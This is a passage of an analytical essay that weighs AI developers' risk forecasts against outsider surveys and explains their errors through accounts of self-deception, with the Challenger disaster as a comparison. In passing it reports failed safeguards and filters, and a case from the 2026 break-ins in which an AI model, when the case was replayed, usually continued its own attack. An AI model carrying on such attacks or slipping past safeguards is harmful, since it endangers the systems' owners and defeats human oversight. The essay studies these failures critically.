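The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice surveyed outsiders about biological risk, and their forecasts erred in opposite directions. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Most of the panel thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, so the panel was too optimistic by at least five years about when a dangerous ability would arrive.

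That February, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. Its better sense of the timing may owe more to information than to judgement, since it could test unreleased models. But if OpenAI had wanted to play down the danger, it probably wouldn't have expressed more worry than the outside experts.

The institute's second survey was about the laboratory trial of 153 novices described earlier. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared three groups of forecasters. The figures are each group's median prediction of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

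| Forecasters | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the outsiders were too pessimistic. They expected AI to help novices much more than it did, even though none of them was selling a model. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

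A person can underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and still overestimate the danger, because AI has improved faster at written tasks than at helping people with physical ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little biological training could match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks when they used language models. Someone who treats such tests as a measure of real danger will tend to overestimate it.

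Some developers narrow a threshold as their models approach it, and there is a hint in the surveys that outsiders also change what they consider dangerous after AI reaches it. The experts on the first panel put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the written test. o3 had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, and fell to 0.2% once the forecasters learned the trial's result. The surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions of an epidemic, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

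### The AI Digest survey

Outsiders have also forecast developers' own risk ratings. Epoch AI analysed a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people predicted AI developments to the end of 2025. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

They still underestimated some of the dangers. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level in each category of its framework:

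| Category | Change in risk level | Median probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | OpenAI raised it |
| Biological and similar weapons | Medium to high | 30% | OpenAI raised it |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | OpenAI raised it |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The three forecasts that can be scored have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The forecasters gave the increases an average probability of 52%, and all three occurred, so they erred towards optimism. Three questions about one company are too few to show a consistent bias.

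The biological forecast may also have been better than its score. The respondents were wrong about OpenAI's use of the "High" rating, but OpenAI first adopted it only as a precaution, and the laboratory trial found that models gave novices little meaningful help. The respondents may therefore have been right to doubt that OpenAI's models could give such help in 2025, though Epoch AI thinks they were wrong.

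Some respondents said they gave low forecasts on Cybench because they expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, which would attract scrutiny. Developers reported high scores anyway, so these outsiders had been too cynical on this point.

These comparisons make commercial interest a less convincing explanation for developers' errors about misuse and capability, since outsiders made similar errors. They are much less informative about safeguards, where developers' record looks worst, because none of the surveys asked whether a particular company's filters or test environments would work. The nearest evidence is that the first biological panel had considerable faith in safeguards. Its median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders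 for synthetic genetic material. That difference is about nine-tenths of the added risk. Nobody has tested the forecast, and it assumed that companies and governments would put the protections in place.

### The "crying wolf" argument

Critics of AI warnings often compare them to the story of the boy who cried wolf. They argue that people should stop listening because developers and safety advocates call each new model dangerous, companies release it anyway, and no catastrophe follows. Their usual example is GPT-2.

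*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes a more careful sceptical case. It reviewed research on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely, and found the research young, often speculative and limited in its methods. It called for better experiments and did not claim that the danger was imaginary. The later laboratory trial, in which AI performed disappointingly, supports the paper's complaint that strong claims had gone beyond the evidence. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop models, and scepticism can also suit a developer's interests.

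Defenders of such warnings usually reply that critics exaggerate modest ones, such as OpenAI's about GPT-2, into predictions of disaster. An unlikely danger will usually not occur even if the warning about it was sound, and some warnings prevent the harm they predict. For example, programmers spent years fixing date-related faults in software before the year 2000, and when few problems occurred at New Year, many people concluded that the fears had been silly.

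False alarms should still reduce trust, though by less than the critics think. Suppose a listener believes a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 20% of a careful developer's alarms are real, compared with 1% of a careless developer's. The listener should give the first alarm a 10.5% chance of being real. After three false alarms, the chance that the developer is careful falls from 50% to about 35%, and the chance that the next alarm is real falls to 7.6%. In the first section's example, restricting a model was worthwhile if the chance of a real alarm was above 2%. It would take 14 false alarms in a row to bring the chance below 2%.

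Only three of the nine scored warnings from developers were too strong, so their record is better than a run of false alarms. Someone who had learned from GPT-2 to ignore such warnings would have dismissed Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities AISI then confirmed. The critics are right that vague warnings can come true but never clearly fail.

Developers claimed too much in seven of the nine promises about safeguards scored in the table, so anyone who trusts their warnings less because of GPT-2 should also trust these promises less.

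## What the record can show about self-deception

A developer that overstates how well its safeguards work may be deceiving itself, lying, reasoning badly or working from poor evidence, and all of these can produce the same public statement. Telling them apart first requires a clear idea of what self-deception is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that.

### Three accounts of self-deception

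The traditional account treats self-deception as lying to oneself. The self-deceiver knows the truth and intentionally gets himself to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two puzzles that this account raises. The self-deceiver would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and fall for a trick he knew was a trick.

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers know or suspect the truth. In his essay "Deception and Division", quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception*, he writes that their evidence must already have convinced them that the unwelcome claim is probably true. For example, a husband has good reason to think his wife is unfaithful, and this suspicion leads him to try to convince himself that she is faithful. To explain how one person can hold such conflicting attitudes, Davidson proposed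 that the mind is divided by a boundary that keeps them apart.

Alfred Mele argues in *Real self-deception* (1997) that self-deception is "explicable without the assistance of mental exotica". In his view, a desire can bias how people handle evidence even if they never intend to deceive themselves. His later work lists conditions that together are enough for self-deception. The main ones are that the belief is false, a motive biased the person's treatment of the evidence, this bias produced the belief, and the evidence the person had favoured the opposite conclusion.

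Mele explains the bias by how much a person would lose from each kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and would hate to give it up because of a false report that its producer exploits farmers. He therefore needs far more evidence to believe that the producer exploits farmers than to believe that it doesn't. If Josh worked for a fair-trade group, wrongly believing the producer was innocent could destroy his credibility, so he would take the bad news more seriously.

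In a third account, from evolutionary biology, Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people deceive themselves to become better at deceiving others. Someone who believes his own false claim shows no signs of lying, doesn't have to keep track of two stories, and may face less punishment if others discover the truth. He can also display more confidence than is justified. Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, mentions a survey in which 94% of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession.

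The evidence for this theory is mixed. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence apparently did not. Critics also point out that people are poor at detecting lies, so a liar may gain little by believing his own lies.

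### Self-deception in an organisation

A company can deceive itself in two senses. Many of its members may each fool themselves in the same way, or the company may adopt a false official position that many of its members do not share.

Davidson's puzzles about self-deception are easier to solve for a company than for a person, because a company's departments really are separate. One team may know that a filter is weak while the executives believe it is strong. If the team hides what it knows, it is deceiving the executives. The case is closer to self-deception if the executives have arranged not to be told.

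On Mele's account, a company can deceive itself even if nobody in it knows the truth. The bias may lie in its procedures, for instance if staff recheck alarming test results but put reassuring ones straight into the system card. On von Hippel and Trivers's account, doubts would be kept from the people who speak for the company so that they could sincerely reassure customers and regulators.

Each account therefore calls for different evidence, and public statements alone provide none of it. Internal messages could show that somebody knew the truth, and records of how staff checked their results could show that the checking was biased. To support the third account, an investigator would need to show that the company's spokespeople were shielded from doubts and that their sincerity helped them persuade others.

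### Four explanations of an optimistic record

| Explanation | Does the developer believe its claim? | Why the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | The available evidence was poor or misleading |
| Unmotivated bias | Yes | A common habit of thought distorted the judgement, whatever the developer wanted |
| Self-deception | Yes, perhaps with some suspicion of the truth | The developer's wishes or interests distorted its handling of the evidence |
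| Deliberate misstatement | No | The developer wanted to mislead others |

Researchers have tried to separate such explanations in construction, where forecasts and results are easier to compare. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, cite a study of 44 urban rail projects that cost 45% more than forecast on average and carried about half the expected passengers. They attribute errors like these to delusion, deception or bad luck.

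Delusion includes the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to go well despite knowing that most similar tasks have run late. In one experiment, students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, although they had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that people make this mistake because they focus on the details of their own plan and neglect the record of similar plans. A developer could do the same by testing a new filter against every attack its staff can think of and forgetting how often earlier filters failed.

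Deception, by contrast, comes from incentives, since a planner who understates costs is more likely to win funding. One planner told the researchers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect delusion where people get little clear feedback on their forecasts, and deception where forecasters' interests differ from those of the people relying on the forecasts.

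| | Interests agree | Interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick, clear feedback** | Weather forecasts: little bias | Release dates for computer games: deception |
| **Slow or unclear feedback** | Small business owners' hopes of success: delusion | Rail projects: both |

In a study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. In the countries studied, rail projects usually competed with one another for government grants, while road agencies received a block of money to divide among their projects. This difference in incentives probably explains part of the gap, though planners also build roads more often and so have more chances to learn.

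AI developers' situation mostly resembles that of the rail projects. They earn money from a release while other people bear much of the possible harm, and they get almost no feedback on their predictions about the gravest risks. Most forecasts were accurate where feedback was quick, as with OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's results on a coding test. But OpenAI also had less to gain from an error there, so the accuracy could be due to feedback, incentives or both.

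The scheme is less helpful for identifying self-deception, because it has no separate category for it. A conflict of interest can lead one planner to lie and another to sincerely believe a forecast that suits him. Even if AI developers' errors grew with their financial stake, an outsider would not know whether the developers had lied or deceived themselves.

### Why an optimistic error may favour neither explanation

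Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two explanations, A and B:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be self-deceived or honest but poorly informed, and that either kind of developer would overrate a new filter 40% of the time. The developer says its filter works, and the filter fails. Both kinds of developer are equally likely to make this mistake (0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1), so the odds of self-deception stay at 1 to 1, even after ten such failures.

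Now suppose the observer learns that the developer double-checked only the alarming test results. If a self-deceived developer would do this 40% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time, the probability of self-deception rises from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented to illustrate why one fact about how a developer reached its conclusion can matter more than a long list of wrong conclusions.

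After merging related cases, 9 errors were too optimistic and 2 were too pessimistic. This lean is weak evidence of self-deception, since all four explanations can produce it. Even honest error can, because a few testers will usually think of fewer attacks than millions of users will, so the evidence available before a release tends to be too reassuring.

### Errors that follow the developer's interest

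A track record is more informative about self-deception if the errors appear where the developer stands to gain from them. The seven overstated safeguard claims seem to fit this pattern, since confidence in a safeguard makes it easier to release a product. But a claim that a safeguard works can hardly be wrong by being too pessimistic. A fairer test would compare claims by one company that differ mainly in how much the company gains from being believed, as the rail and road study roughly does.

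The scored cases give mixed evidence of self-deception. Anthropic had little obvious to gain from leaving its biological filters off for contractors, and because the same setting had disabled logging, it had no record of dangerous conversations to misread. This looks like a careless but honest error. The company's narrower threshold for novel biological weapons looks more like self-deception, because the new wording spared it from saying that its models might have crossed the old one. OpenAI's warning in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices make biological weapons points the other way, because it was inconvenient for a company that wanted to release them.

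### Errors repeated after correction

A developer has less excuse for a mistake if it has made the same kind before and others have pointed it out. Repeating the mistake also makes it more plausible that something other than a lack of evidence is responsible.

xAI's record fits this description best, because a change to Grok's instructions led to the antisemitic posts two months after the company had promised to review such changes. OpenAI's containment also failed again about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But safeguards can fail for a new reason each time, so repeated failures are weaker evidence of self-deception than repeated use of a discredited method.

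OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their methods after criticism or failure. Anthropic greatly expanded its monitoring after METR recommended it. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, but later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a problem in its own tests. A company determined to believe its products were safe would have found reasons to ignore these warnings.

### Stricter scrutiny of bad news

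The clearest sign of the bias Mele describes comes from the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic apparently followed up only with the five employees who had given worrying answers, and all five then changed their minds.

Checking only the answers on one side can mislead even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 employees answer a question about danger. Fifty believe the answer is yes and 50 believe it is no, but one in five of each group ticks the wrong box. Fifty people will tick yes, including 10 by mistake. If the company questions only those 50, the 10 will correct themselves and the count of yes answers will fall to 40, which is too low. Questioning everyone, or no one, would give the correct count of 50.

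Anthropic may have questioned the five because their answers were surprising rather than because they were unwelcome, which would be an unmotivated bias. The test is whether the company also checks surprising good news, and in at least one case it did. After the break-ins of 2026, it replayed the case of the model that had stopped its own attack, found that the model usually kept going, and published that unwelcome result.

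Another reason the survey falls short of Mele's conditions is that nobody has shown Anthropic's conclusion to be false. METR criticised the survey but agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. Nobody has shown any of the other ratings of misalignment risk to be false either. Self-deception would matter most in these ratings, but an observer cannot establish it without first knowing that they were wrong.

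### Alarm that serves the developer

Self-interest is harder to detect in developers' predictions because warnings can be profitable as well as reassurance. A warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which can attract customers and investors. Critics accused OpenAI of promoting GPT-2 this way, and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview brought Anthropic much publicity. Warnings can also help a large company argue for regulation that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot, or for restrictions on downloadable models that compete with its own. An overly pessimistic prediction therefore does not prove that the developer was disinterested.

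A developer may also sincerely hold exaggerated fears. Philosophers call it "twisted" self-deception when a motive leads someone to believe something he does not want to be true, as when a jealous husband decides on scant evidence that his wife is having an affair. Mele's account can explain this too. If the husband dreads being made a fool of more than he dreads wrongly suspecting his wife, he will need little evidence to suspect her. A safety team that dreads missing a catastrophe might overestimate danger for a similar reason.

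If optimism and alarm both count as self-serving, however, any error fits the theory that self-interest distorts developers' judgement, so the theory can't explain why they made one error rather than another. Critics should say in advance which errors a particular interest would produce. A company that sells access to its models would probably gain most by making them seem powerful but firmly under control, so we would expect it to overstate both its warnings about what they can do and its claims about safeguards. The record supports only the prediction about safeguards, since developers overstated seven of nine safeguard claims but only three of nine warnings.

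OpenAI gave up or postponed sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of sincere concern than a speech about danger. But outsiders can misjudge how much a company has given up. Anthropic appeared to sacrifice a lucrative product when it withheld Mythos Preview, although it had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Developers' later accounts of their own caution deserve the same scrutiny. OpenAI later described its caution over GPT-2 as "outsized", a view that suits a company that now prefers frequent releases.

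### Challenger, where the internal estimates are known

Outsiders rarely learn what different people inside an organisation thought of the same risk, but they did after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers at NASA, the US space agency. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

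Feynman found a similar range of estimates for the main engines alone:

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers who worked for the manufacturer were much more optimistic than those at Marshall. We would expect this if self-interest affected the estimates, but four estimates are too few to establish that it did.

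Later flights strongly favoured the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) reports that the shuttle flew 133 successful missions and suffered two fatal failures. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about 39% if every flight had carried a risk of 1 in 100, and about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

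NASA had also set aside better evidence. A contractor found that the solid-fuel boosters failed about once in 40 flights, but its NASA sponsor changed the rate to 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, citing "engineering judgment". Jones traces the habit to the Apollo moon programme, where an early calculation predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing them. Apollo then succeeded, partly because fear of those odds had made its staff extremely careful, and NASA concluded that risk analysis was too pessimistic.

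Standards also slipped as flights continued. For the turbine blades in one engine pump, the original rule required two samples to run for twice the permitted time without failing, and aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure. NASA instead set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which it had first found cracks. It then argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman thought these changes came from pressure to keep to the launch schedule, and that people justified them with "apparently logical arguments". AI developers have narrowed their thresholds in a similar way, though Anthropic kept strict biological filters on most of its products after it changed its definition.

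Despite this evidence, people who have studied Challenger disagree about the explanation. Feynman thought managers may have deliberately exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure government funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Trivers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, combines the two. He treats the agency's leaders as its conscious part, and thinks NASA's incentives led it to confine the troubling evidence to parts of the organisation that were "inaccessible to consciousness".

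The sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation, the "normalization of deviance", depends less on anyone's wishes. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers repaired the booster seals after each problem, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA gradually accepted damage that should have alarmed it. Jones adds that NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 after the accident. He may have believed it or been defending the agency. The internal estimates make it hard to blame the managers' error on a lack of evidence, but they do not show which of the other three explanations is right.

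### Why the AI record has no such estimates

People outside the AI companies cannot compare the risk claims in the record with what the companies' own safety staff believed. Developers mostly publish words such as "low", and their safety staff do not publish separate estimates. If an engineer privately put a risk at 1% and the company called it "very low", an outsider could not tell whether they disagreed. Anthropic came closest to providing separate estimates when it surveyed its staff, but it asked what a model could do, not how likely it was to cause a disaster, and it reported the answers only after its follow-up. David Robinson's quoted criticisms of OpenAI do not include an estimate of his own either.

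Investigators of AI developers also have less power than those who investigated NASA. A presidential commission could question NASA's engineers separately from its managers and publish what they said. METR has read unredacted reports and questioned Anthropic, but only by agreement with the company, which can veto or redact METR's reviews.

Even if staff estimates became public, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were more accurate than the company's. Feynman could compare NASA's figures with nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. There is no comparable history of AI systems causing or narrowly avoiding catastrophes, so a large gap between engineers' and executives' estimates would show that at least one group was badly wrong, but not which.
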